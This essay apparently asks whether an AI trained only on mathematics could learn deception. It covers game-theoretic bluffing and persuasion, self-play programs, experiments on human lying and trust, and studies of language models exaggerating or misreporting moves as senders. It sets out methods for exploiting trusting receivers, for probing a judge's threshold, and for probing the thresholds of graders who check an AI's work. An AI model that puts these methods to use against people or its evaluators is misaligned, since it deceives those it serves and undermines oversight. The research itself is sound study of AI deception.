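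How often she matches with the 2 comes from the same kind of equation. With the 1, he loses $1 if he passes. If he bets, he loses $2 when she has the 3. When she has the 2, he loses $2 if she matches and gains $1 if she doesn't. Betting and passing lose him the same amount on average if she matches with the 2 one time in three.

Kuhn found that the first player can bet the 3 as often as he likes if he adjusts his other frequencies to match. Whatever frequency he chooses, he loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand against perfect play. Kuhn thought this loss was plausibly due to having to act first.

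Kuhn also worked out what happens when the bet and the opening stake differ. If the bet is half the stake, the first player always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 a fifth of the time. If the bet is between one and two times the stake, only the second player bluffs. These frequencies depend only on the sizes of the bet and the stake, although, as Kuhn noted, people usually think of bluffing as psychological.

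### How self-play finds the bluff

A program can find these frequencies without anyone setting up the equations. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) explains a method in which a program plays against itself and records its *regret*, which is how much better another choice would have done.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows rock and loses to paper would have drawn with paper and won with scissors. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, his regret is 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a rule called *regret matching*, the probability that he makes each move next time is proportional to its total regret so far, so he shows paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3.

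*Counterfactual regret minimization* extends this to games with several moves. The program keeps a separate record for every situation in which a player might have to choose, such as holding the 1 with the first move to make. Three-card poker has 12 of these situations. The record for the first player's 1 begins like this:

1. At the start, both players choose at random, with equal chances of either move. Passing with the 1 loses $1.25 on average, because the player sometimes matches a bet that he can't win. Betting loses only $0.50, because the opponent gives up half the time. An even mixture of the two loses $0.875, so the regret is +0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing.
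2. In the second round, the program always bets the 1, because only betting has positive regret. But the opponent's record has changed too. In the first round, bets came from the 1 as often as from the 3, so she now always matches with the 2, as she does with the 3. Betting the 1 loses $2, and passing would have lost $1, which adds 1 to the regret for passing.
3. The totals are now 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, so in the third round the program bets the 1 with probability 0.375.

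The frequencies keep changing from round to round, but in any two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, their averages approach an equilibrium. At equilibrium in Kuhn's game, a player bets the 1 a third as often as the 3. The program learns this from the rules and payoffs alone, by playing against itself. It keeps no record of what the opponent believes, yet the bet it learns to make with the 1 is a bluff in Sobel's sense.

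The guarantee is weaker in other games. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if every player uses regret matching, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of *correlated equilibria*, but not necessarily any single one of them (Strass, 2026, *Counterfactual Regret Minimisation*). In a correlated equilibrium, players may base their choices on a shared random signal, such as a coin toss that decides which film a couple will see. A seller and a buyer, or an engineer and a council, have partly shared interests, so the result for poker doesn't carry over to them.

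### From three cards to poker and Stratego

Kuhn believed that only the amount of computation required kept real poker from being solved. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta presented Cepheus, a program that plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand from it on average.

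When poker players can choose how much to bet, there are far too many situations to solve in advance. Burch (2017) describes a method that instead looks a limited number of moves ahead during play and estimates the value of what follows. DeepStack, a program that used this method, beat a group of 33 professionals. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself and beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019, though self-play with six players is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

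Players hide more information in the board game Stratego, where each conceals the ranks of 40 pieces. DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game through self-play and in 2022 ranked among the top three players on a website for human experts. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were its strongest. Its opponent tried to ambush the weak piece with a spy and lost the spy. In 2025 another self-play program, Ataraxos, played far better than the best humans after training that cost a few thousand dollars.

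These results show that deceptive play can come from the rules alone in games much larger than Kuhn's. But the rules of poker and Stratego specify what every player wants and which moves each can make, while someone trying to influence a city council has to find out what the people involved want and what they can do.

### Learning to be vague

Condorelli and Furlan tested whether simple learning programs would reach the equilibria of Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. They used six states, spaced 0.2 apart between 0 and 1, and six messages that had no meaning at the start. The receiver chose from 11 actions. As in the bridge example, the receiver's payoff was highest when its action matched the state, and the sender's was highest when the action exceeded the state by the bias.

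The sender kept a table of estimated payoffs for each message in each state, and the receiver kept a table of estimated payoffs for each action after each message. Each program usually made the choice with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another, less often as time went on. After every round, it moved the estimate for the choice it had just made a tenth of the way toward the payoff it received. Neither program used Bayes' rule or any description of the other player.

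Condorelli and Furlan ran this 1,000 times at each of 101 levels of bias. Play usually settled within a million rounds, and the sender became vaguer as the bias grew:

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Where the programs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Sender reveals the exact state | The same |
| About 0.05 | Sender reveals the exact state | A vaguer equilibrium |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | Sender reveals part of the truth | The same, or the next most informative one |
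| Above 0.3 | Babbling | Babbling |

At most levels of bias, the programs reached an exact equilibrium with high precision. At the other levels, a program could have gained at most about 0.00085 on average by switching to its best reply. For comparison, a receiver who learns nothing in this game has an expected loss of about 0.117.

Two programs given no theory had therefore learned roughly what Crawford and Sobel proved. Their messages had no accepted meaning, so the programs had not learned to lie. This kind of vagueness isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition either.

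*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a similar sender facing a more capable receiver, which always knows the sender's current habits and makes the best reply to them. When the two players want the same thing, the sender learns to communicate even if it starts by babbling. Suppose it happens to use one message slightly more often in one state. The receiver then responds to that message with an action slightly closer to that state, which raises the sender's payoff there, so the sender uses the message there even more. In simulations with 21 states, the players always ended up with at least 98 percent of the possible benefit from communication. This is one explanation of how communication can start even though babbling is always an equilibrium.

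A biased sender never settles on a strategy. Calvano and colleagues prove that it doesn't converge to any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria if its bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states. In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same message for all the highest states and kept exaggerating about the others. In state 0.30, for example, it would learn to use the message for 0.35, while in state 0.35 it moved on to a higher one.

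Eventually the sender hardly ever sent the lowest message except when experimenting at random, so the receiver took it to mean an average state. The sender then began to use it in states near the middle, and the cycle continued. Both players did better on average than in the best equilibrium, because the receiver kept adjusting for the exaggeration and learned more than the theory predicts.

Calvano and colleagues attribute the cycling to experimentation, which never stops in their model but gradually disappears in Condorelli and Furlan's. What a system learns from a game may therefore depend on how it learns as well as on the game's rules. Calvano and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that a sender might make increasingly extreme claims if the receiver adapts more slowly.

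### From mathematics problems to games

All these programs practiced the game they were learning. A mathematics-only AI would practice proofs and calculations, and would have to transfer what it learned to dealings with another player. Two studies from 2025 are relevant, though neither tests this transfer directly.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, gave a language model, Qwen3-14B-Base, further training on mathematics problems alone. One version learned by fine-tuning, which meant imitating a larger model's worked solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which meant trying the problems itself and getting a reward for correct answers. They then tested both on mathematics and on other subjects. The table gives average scores in percent:

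| Type of test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, medicine, coding and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning in the second row, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

The largest gain outside mathematics was on a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 after reinforcement learning. Working out which actions lead to a goal is part of strategy, so this is some evidence that mathematical training could help. But none of the tests involved an opponent. The model had also learned from general text before the experiment, and mathematics problems teach little about conversation, so its gains in conversation probably came from abilities it already had, which the training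 made easier to use.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Like an Economist*, tested their model in games. They took a smaller language model that was already good at reasoning and trained it on economics problems, first with 868 worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning on 1,800 questions. On 300 new questions, its correct answers rose from 145 to 186.

The model then played ten unfamiliar games against itself, 20 times each. The share of games that ended in an equilibrium rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and two of the ten accounted for most of the rise. Neither player in these games had private information, so there was nothing to conceal or bluff about.

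Zhou and colleagues also tested the model against OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in ten other games, some of which did involve hidden information. Its average win rate rose from 0.49 to 0.56. In Kuhn's three-card poker it rose from 0.30 to 0.70 over ten trials, but a general-purpose model without the economics training also scored 0.70. The edge between perfect players of Kuhn's game is less than six cents a hand, so ten trials are far too few to show whether a model bluffs at the right frequency.

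The training problems covered game theory, including questions about equilibria, and psychological biases in how people choose, so they were not purely mathematical either. Any improvement could have come from reading about strategy or people, so the study doesn't show that a mathematics-only AI would improve similarly.

### Learning from more than mathematics

The difficulty of the mathematics is unlikely to protect anyone. Most worked examples in the basic models of signaling need only algebra and some probability, and in 2026 AI systems solved famous open problems far harder than anything in those models. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models can, at least some of the time, state the exact ranges in Crawford and Sobel's game if they are told how many there are.

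But the leading AI systems for mathematics are mostly language models, which learn from general text before anyone trains them to prove theorems. That text includes many descriptions of people lying, persuading and being fooled. The success of these systems shows that a machine can handle the mathematics, but not that one could become as capable after learning from mathematics alone.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, came closer to a mathematics-only AI. Its language model was trained on about 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs, with no human examples, and the full system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. But it worked in a formal language for plane geometry, which cannot describe a buyer, a seller or a payoff. A system that covered mathematics more widely could describe all three, and could in principle use the methods used to find the bluff in Kuhn's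 game.

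## Do such strategies work on people without knowledge of people?

The simplest strategies often do. In one experiment, about four in five people followed a stranger's advice, so a sender could profit from a plain lie without knowing much about them. More refined strategies, such as the prosecutor's blood test, depend on facts about the listener that the theory doesn't supply. A sender who guesses those facts wrongly may gain nothing, and one who is very unsure of them often does best by being almost honest.

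### Four missing facts

Kamenica and Gentzkow proved which test is best for the prosecutor if the judge has a given prior, convicts above a given threshold and follows Bayes' rule. Mathematics can't tell him whether a real judge fits that description. He would need to know four things about her:

- What his messages mean to her. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations*, retell an example by the philosopher David Lewis. A sexton hangs no lantern, one or two in a church belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. The three signals can stand for the three possibilities in six ways, and each way is an equilibrium if both men use it. A sexton who knew the theory but not the agreement would have to pick one of the six. On average his signal would be right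 one time in three, no better than hanging lanterns at random.
- What she believes beforehand. The blood test raises a judge's belief in guilt to 0.5 if she starts at 0.3, but only to 0.37 if she starts at 0.2.
- What she wants. Her threshold depends on how much worse she considers convicting an innocent person than acquitting a guilty one.
- How she departs from Bayes' rule. She may, for example, give new evidence too little weight.

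Economists often describe such departures with a formula by David Grether, which Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use to imitate different kinds of people. For two states, it amounts to

$$\text{new odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty. Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A person with a β below 1 learns too little from evidence, and one with an α below 1 pays too little attention to the prior.

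### The price of not knowing the judge

The numbers that follow extend the prosecutor example and don't come from any study of judges. Suppose that he orders the blood test that matches every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. He expects 60 convictions per 100 defendants, but the judge may not be as he imagines:

| The actual judge | Her belief after a match | Convictions | Most he could win if he knew her |
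|---|---|---|---|
| As he imagines | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
| Convicts only at 0.6 or above | 0.50 | 0 | 50 |
| Starts at 0.29 instead of 0.3 | 0.49 | 0 | 59 |
| Underweights evidence (β = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0 | 43 |
| Underweights the prior (α = 0.5) | 0.60 | 60 | 76 |

The test fails completely in three of these cases because he designed it to leave her only just willing to convict. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that a tiny change in the receiver's prior can cause a sudden drop in the sender's payoff if he can't change his scheme. If he knows about the change and can adjust the scheme, his payoff changes only gradually, as it does here from 60 to 59.

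Knowing that people tend to neglect the prior would not be enough for him. That habit helps him with this judge, but it would hurt him if her prior were 0.8 and she convicted only at 0.9. He could then win 89 convictions from a judge who followed Bayes' rule but only 84 from one with an α of 0.5. Cheng and colleagues cite a theorem by de Clippel and Zhang that, for a broad class of such errors, no way of updating is better for the sender than another in every persuasion problem.

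Now suppose that he knows everything about her except her threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. If he designs a test that raises her belief to x after a match, a fraction 0.3/x of defendants will match. The chance that her threshold is no higher than x is (x − 0.5)/0.4. For x in this range, his expected share of convictions is therefore

$$\frac{0.3}{x} \times \frac{x - 0.5}{0.4} = 0.75\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{x}\right)$$

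| Belief he aims for | Expected convictions |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 1 (the DNA test) | 30% |

The prosecutor does best to aim for a 0.9 probability of guilt, which satisfies even the strictest judge. If he knew the judge's threshold, he would win convictions against 44 percent of defendants on average, and 60 percent when the threshold was 0.5. His ignorance helps innocent defendants, because the judge convicts about 3 innocent people per 100 defendants when he aims for 0.9, compared with 30 when he knows that her threshold is 0.5. If the threshold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, his best choice would be the DNA test, which fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty.

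Ignorance has this effect because a more accurate test gives the prosecutor fewer matches but persuades more kinds of judge. When every threshold in the range is equally likely, persuading more judges always outweighs the lost matches. It may not if he thinks most judges are lenient. Suppose some judges have a threshold of 0.5 and the rest 0.9. If more than five in nine are lenient, he does better to use the original blood test and accept that the strict ones will acquit everybody. So uncertainty protects the judge only if the prosecutor thinks she is likely enough to be strict.

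### Lying to strangers

A plain lie requires much less information. *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (Gneezy, 2005) tested how willing people are to tell one and how willing others are to believe it. According to *Deception: The Role of Guilt* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013), only the sender knew what options A and B would pay each player. The sender claimed that one of them would earn the receiver more, and the receiver then chose. In all three versions, A paid the receiver more and B paid the sender more.

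To separate dislike of lying from concern for the other player, Gneezy also let some people choose an option directly, with no message. The experimenter carried out their choice with 80 percent probability, to match how often receivers followed the messages.

| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
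| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

About 80 percent of receivers followed the advice, and senders expected about that many to do so. In the last version, a sender who lied would get $15 if the receiver followed the advice and $5 otherwise, or $13 on average. Telling the truth would bring in $7 on average. Lying paid more than telling the truth as long as more than half of receivers followed the advice, so a sender needed to know only that people usually believe what they hear.

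A theorist couldn't have predicted that level of trust from the mathematics alone. The receivers didn't know how the options paid, so they couldn't tell whether the sender's interests conflicted with theirs, and the theorist would have had to guess what they assumed about the sender's interests. A theorist who also assumed that people care only about money would have expected every sender to lie, but at least 48 percent told the truth in each version.

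How far this trust can be exploited depends on why so many told the truth. Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, found the results fit the hypothesis that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome. If so, the number who lied should be a roughly constant fraction of the number who wanted B. The fractions calculated from the table are 55, 40 and 57 percent. Hurkens and Kartik also ran new experiments and couldn't reject the hypothesis.

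Battigalli and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to guilt. In their model, a sender feels guiltier the further the receiver's payoff falls below what the sender thinks the receiver expected. Lying is therefore rarest when it gains the sender $1 and costs the receiver $10. The model also allows people to lie without guilt when nobody expects the truth. The poker player Phil Hellmuth lied to an opponent about a hand they had just finished, although he writes that he never lies outside poker.

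On either account, receivers can reasonably trust strangers because many strangers are reluctant to lie. An AI without that reluctance could exploit this trust, at least until receivers learned to treat it differently.

People also mislead each other with true statements, and this does require a good guess about the listener. *Who's the deceiver?* (Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Matthias Sutter in which about 30 percent of senders told the truth because they expected the receiver to disbelieve it. If receivers were as trusting as Gneezy's, these senders would have done better to lie, so even people can misjudge how much others trust them.

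Blazquiz-Pulido and colleagues doubted that senders always report their intentions honestly afterwards. They had the same senders play a second game in which the message determined the payments, so senders could not count on being disbelieved. By comparing the two games, they concluded that 62.5 percent of senders had tried to deceive in the first one. The earlier method, which relied on what senders said they expected, would have identified only 49.1 percent. Only about 9 percent of receivers said they had ignored the message.

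### Advisers with a known bias

In Cai and Wang's (2006) experiment, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, receivers relied on senders' messages more than theory predicts, even though they knew that the senders had a reason to mislead them. The experiment used Crawford and Sobel's game, in which a biased adviser is predicted to become vague. The senders' messages also revealed more than predicted, but players earned on average almost exactly what they would have in the most informative equilibrium.

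Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found the same pattern in Taiwan. They used a five-state version and a simpler three-state one, and the sender had a reason to exaggerate in both.

The theory correctly predicted that advisers would reveal less as their interests moved further from the receiver's. Fréchette and colleagues credit John Dickhaut and others with the first test of this prediction, in 1995. The theory did not predict how honest or trusting people would be. Models in which people reason only a few steps beyond a message's literal meaning do better, but researchers have to observe people to find the number of steps.

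Exaggeration works better on people who trust too much. A bridge engineer who knew the equilibrium but not the council would report a broad range even if the council would have believed an exaggerated figure, so he would deceive it less than he could.

Trust also affects trade in a market like the one for used cars. Fréchette and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Robert Forsythe and others in which theory predicted no trade, with or without free messages. More trade took place when the experimenters allowed messages, partly because buyers believed too much of what sellers told them.

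This advantage may not last. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) studied two senders who competed to influence one receiver, with each sender's preferences hidden from the other participants. Both senders exaggerated more and more as the experiment went on, until communication began to break down.

### Hiding bad news

Unraveling depends on receivers assuming the worst about senders who stay silent. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), senders who could prove what they knew disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were right on average. Without repeated feedback on their guesses, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence.

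Hiding therefore works better than the unraveling theorem predicts. In the used-car market where sellers can prove quality, the price of a silent seller's car falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 as buyers reason further. A seller whose car is worth 0.1 gains from silence at any of these prices, so he doesn't need to know how far his buyer reasons. The seller of a worthless car never loses by hiding its quality. Only sellers of somewhat better cars need a good estimate of how suspicious buyers are.

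Fréchette and colleagues also cite field studies in which unraveling failed for nutrition labels on food and hygiene grades in restaurants.

### The prosecutor in the laboratory

Fréchette and colleagues turned the prosecutor's problem into a guessing game. The color is red one time in three and blue otherwise. The receiver earns money by guessing the color correctly, and the sender earns money whenever the receiver guesses red. The sender first chooses a public rule for sending messages. After learning the color, the sender can secretly revise the rule, but with a known probability the original rule still determines the message. The experimenters varied this probability, which measures commitment. In some versions senders could lie about the color, and in others they could withhold it but not lie.

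As the theory predicts, more commitment made messages more informative when senders could lie and less informative when they could only withhold information. The theory also predicts that the two versions are equally informative under full commitment, but receivers learned more in the one where senders couldn't lie. One reason was that some senders with a great deal of commitment behaved as if they had none, lying freely when they could and disclosing fully when they couldn't.

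This makes the prosecutor's strategy less effective in practice, since some people who could use it don't recognize the opportunity. It also gives rules against false statements a benefit that isn't captured in the theory. But an AI that could solve the problem would not necessarily overlook the opportunity.

The receivers' behavior matters more for such an AI. Fréchette and colleagues' *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (2022) describes a simplified version with 70 participants, full commitment and only two messages, "red" and "blue". In theory, the sender's best rule is to say "red" whenever the state is red and half the time when it is blue. A receiver who gets the message "red" should then put the probability that the state is red at exactly 0.5, and two-thirds of all guesses should be red.

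The actual receivers were much less predictable. When the chance of red was at least 0.5, they should always have guessed red, but they did so only 57 percent of the time. When the chance was lower, they still guessed red 11 percent of the time. Some guessed blue even when the message proved that the state was red.

The choice of words also mattered, though in theory it shouldn't. When the chance of red was at least 0.5, receivers guessed red 62 percent of the time after the message "red" and only 38 percent after the message "blue". A sender who chose labels arbitrarily, as the theory allows, would lose much of the benefit.

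For 89 percent of receivers, a single individual threshold accounted for more than four-fifths of their guesses. About a quarter of receivers had thresholds within 5 percentage points of the one Bayes' rule implies, while others demanded far more or far less evidence. The prosecutor who doesn't know the receiver's threshold is therefore closer to the real situation than the one who knows it exactly.

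If receivers guessed red after 62 percent of "red" messages and 5 percent of "blue" messages, then under the theoretically best rule they would guess red about 43 percent of the time, not 67. The true figure would probably be lower, because receivers responded less to weaker evidence and this rule provides the weakest evidence that should persuade anyone. Still, Fréchette and colleagues found that senders could do better by mixing truth and falsehood than by revealing everything, and that revealing everything was better than revealing nothing. Mixing was therefore profitable, as the theory predicts, even though the receivers didn't fit its assumptions.

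Another version, with 72 participants, tested how senders adjust to a stricter receiver. Receivers earned $2 for correctly guessing blue but only 67 cents for correctly guessing red, so a rational receiver would guess red only if its probability was at least 3/4. Senders became more informative, but by less than the theory predicted. Their average on the measure Fréchette and colleagues used rose from 0.30 to 0.42, instead of from 0.25 to 0.63. Some senders chose rules that suited the old threshold but were too weak for the new one, like the prosecutor who aims for 0.5 when the judge requires 0.6.

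In these games, the experimenters set the odds and payments and enforced commitments. A sender trying to influence a real judge or council would have to work out the odds and payoffs and find a way to make commitments binding.

### Finding the threshold by trial and error

A sender who can observe how people respond may not need to know about them in advance. Suppose that the judge's threshold is 0.62, and the prosecutor knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. He can order a test aimed at the middle of that range, see whether she convicts after a match, and then repeat this with the half of the range that remains:

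| Test aimed at | Her verdict after a match | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Convicts | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 0.6 | Acquits | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 0.65 | Convicts | 0.6 to 0.65 |
| 0.625 | Convicts | 0.6 to 0.625 |
| 0.6125 | Acquits | 0.6125 to 0.625 |

The prosecutor learns something only when a defendant matches, so these five verdicts would take about 11 cases on average. After that, he could aim for 0.625 and get 48 percent of defendants convicted, almost exactly as many as if he knew the judge's threshold. This method works for any judge with a fixed threshold and requires no theory of why she has it.

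Inconsistent judges take longer to learn about. Suppose the prosecutor wants to know whether a judge with a given belief convicts 62 percent of the time or 38 percent. He would need about 45 verdicts at that belief to have a 95 percent chance of getting the answer right. Collecting them might take years in a courtroom, but a system that talks to thousands of people a day could do it quickly.

The method also requires the prosecutor to choose the tests, see the verdicts and meet the same judge repeatedly, or judges similar enough that what he learns about one applies to the next. To work out what belief a match produces, he also has to know the judge's prior and how she updates. If he doesn't, he can still look for the least accurate test that persuades her, but that test may not work when the facts of the case change.

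A judge who realizes what he is doing can mislead him in turn. Suppose her threshold is 0.5 but she acquits in all five trials. He will conclude that it is close to 0.9 and order much more accurate tests from then on. She would make about three extra mistakes by acquitting falsely, but the better tests would prevent about 27 mistakes in every 100 later cases. This is worthwhile only if she expects to deal with him for a long time. If he learned from many strangers and met each only once, none would have a reason to pretend.

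Receivers can learn from experience too, as the feedback in Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests. Whether experience helps the sender or the receiver more depends on who learns the outcome. A buyer finds out whether her car runs, but a judge may never learn whether the person she convicted was guilty.

Mathematicians who grade an AI's explanations give it some of this access. The AI could use the same halving method to find out how thorough an argument must be before they accept it.

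### Language models as stand-ins for people

A sender without access to the audience could practice on a language model that imitates that audience. Dütting and colleagues propose this for advertising. A clothing brand chooses a slogan for a product line and a rule for discounting individual products. The slogan affects what a group of customers, such as outdoor enthusiasts, believes about the whole line, and the customers then learn something about each product from the discounts.

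In experiments by Dütting and colleagues, language models estimated what customers would believe after reading a slogan and searched for better slogans. An ordinary mathematical solver, which needed no knowledge of people, calculated the best discount rule for those beliefs. Dütting and colleagues also cite work by Harris and others on learning the best recommendations by questioning a language model that plays a receiver whose prior is unknown.

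Cheng and colleagues use a setting closer to the prosecutor's. They took criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and divided the evidence into pieces. In one case, a woman testified that George Gowens tore a banknote from her hand and insisted she was not drunk at the time. Language models played the court, received the evidence in three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict.

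The researchers instructed the models to update their beliefs in different ways, including by Bayes' rule and by Grether's formula. Large models could follow these instructions fairly well, but small ones often couldn't. Further training reduced the small models' errors by 26.5 percent in settings the training hadn't covered.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as persuaders. Those trained on varied kinds of receiver changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more than those trained only on Bayesian receivers. They kept an advantage when the listener was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. This is evidence that a persuader benefits from knowing how audiences differ, though the listener was a language model rather than a person.

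Simulated people may be misleading guides to real ones. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that language models can overestimate how rational people are. When they let models update beliefs in their own way, the models stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule. A persuader who practiced on such models might be unprepared for a real judge who underweights evidence.

A rough estimate can be good enough, however, if the sender allows for error. If the prosecutor aims for a belief of 0.55 instead of 0.5, he wins convictions against 55 percent of defendants instead of 60, which is a small loss. His test then still works on a judge who starts at 0.26, while the original test fails even on one who starts at 0.29.

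Access to other systems therefore matters as much as training data. A mathematics-only AI could do the solver's part of Dütting and colleagues' method and leave the rest to a language model. To keep the AI ignorant of people, developers would have to stop it from consulting such models as well as from reading about people.

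## Do AI models that know the theory act on it?

Language models' training data includes the theory of signaling, and experimenters have put models in the positions of the engineer and the prosecutor to see what they do. A model's *ability* is what it can work out when asked for a strategy, while its *inclination* is what it does without being asked. In one experiment, some models could state the equilibrium strategy almost exactly, but none of them used it without a hint.

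These models were trained on text about lying, selling and negotiating as well as mathematics, and their developers have usually also trained them to be helpful and honest. If one of them deceives, we can't tell whether it learned to do so from the theory or from the other text. A model that knows the theory but doesn't deceive shows that knowing the theory is not enough to make a system use it. But the model's restraint may come from its honesty training, which a system trained only on mathematics might never have had.

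### Language models as the engineer

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game, with the same payoffs as in the bridge example. Each model read the state, a number between 0 and 1, and its own bias, then wrote one short message to a receiver who would choose an action. One version of the prompt only described the payoffs, another told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third said that accurate and honest communication was important. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, including those from some later variations.

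In theory, a sender with a bias of 0.12 should say only which of two ranges the state falls in. The models instead added their bias to the state and reported the sum. If the state was 0.40 and the bias 0.12, the typical message would be just "0.52". The table compares how much these messages revealed with how much they would reveal in equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything):

| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
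|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact state | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

(The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages.)

The models became less informative as their bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as they would in equilibrium. The wording of the prompt made almost no difference. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5 percent of messages were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. A third of the prompts stressed honesty, so the models must have added the bias in nearly all of those cases too.

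Calling these senders truthful is therefore only partly right. A receiver who knows to subtract the bias learns the exact state, but one who takes "0.52" as a report of the state overestimates it by 0.12. Whether the message is a lie in Sobel's sense depends on what a number means in this game. The message is false as a report of the state, but it could also be a recommendation to choose 0.52.

### With a hint

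To test ability, the researchers told each model how many ranges the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. The four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often named a range that belongs to the equilibrium. The other four models almost never did.

In a further test, the researchers asked the models for two more ranges than any equilibrium can have. With a bias of 0.12, for instance, they asked for four ranges, but the formula would give the lowest one a length of −0.47. A model that does the calculation might detect the problem, while one that merely follows instructions would produce four ranges anyway.

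| Model | Named an equilibrium range when told the right number | Named one when told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| The four models without reasoning | Almost never | Never |

Only Gemini 3.5 Flash overrode the instruction with any frequency. GPT-5.5 tended to comply, using labels such as "Interval 9". It may have computed the ranges when the number was right, or it may fill in a familiar pattern for any number it is given.

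These percentages come directly from the text of the messages, because the program the researchers had planned to use misread them. It treated the 7 in "Interval 7" as a value on the same scale as 0.51, so GPT-5.5 seemed to be using two ranges when it was stating a seven-range equilibrium in 80 percent of its messages.

Even Gemini's corrections don't show that it derived the strategy. The formula for the boundaries is standard, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues think it was very likely in the models' training data. A better test would change the game so that the usual formula gives the wrong answer. Suppose expensive repairs are more common than cheap ones, with a probability density of 2t instead of a uniform one. With a bias of 0.12, the boundary between two ranges then moves from 0.26 to about 0.37. A model that relied on memory would probably still give 0.26.

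### Why revealing the state paid

Following the hint usually made the models worse off, raising a model's own loss in 29 of 32 cases (eight models at four levels of bias). This happened because the receiver was a statistical program trained on four-fifths of the messages a model had sent under given conditions, together with the true states. It then interpreted the remaining messages based on that training.

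Such a receiver subtracts any constant exaggeration. If the sender is vague, however, the receiver has to guess the middle of a range, and the resulting errors hurt both sides. With a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss depends on how the two behave:

| Sender | Receiver | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adds the bias to the state | Takes the number literally | Less than 0.001 |
| Adds the bias to the state | Subtracts the bias | 0.014 |
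| Names one of two ranges | Chooses the midpoint | 0.050 |
| Babbles | Always chooses 0.5 | 0.098 |

The theoretical engineer can't get the 0.014 because he would be tempted to exaggerate by more. That temptation disappears when the receiver studies the sender's whole pattern of messages before acting. The sender is then in much the same position as one who has committed to a rule, and with these payoffs a committed sender does best by revealing everything.

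The prompts described a single exchange with a receiver who would read the message and act. They didn't explain how the receiver worked, so knowledge of that can't be why the models revealed the state. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models could play the equilibrium but weren't inclined to. They add that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if being vague benefited them.

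### Misreporting a move

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) describes experiments in which a language model could gain by sending a false message, though the prompts did not suggest lying. The main game was Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if both make the same choice and the other wins if they differ. The model secretly chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who had yet to choose. If the model needed a match to win and had picked A, it could gain by announcing B, provided the other player believed it and therefore chose A.

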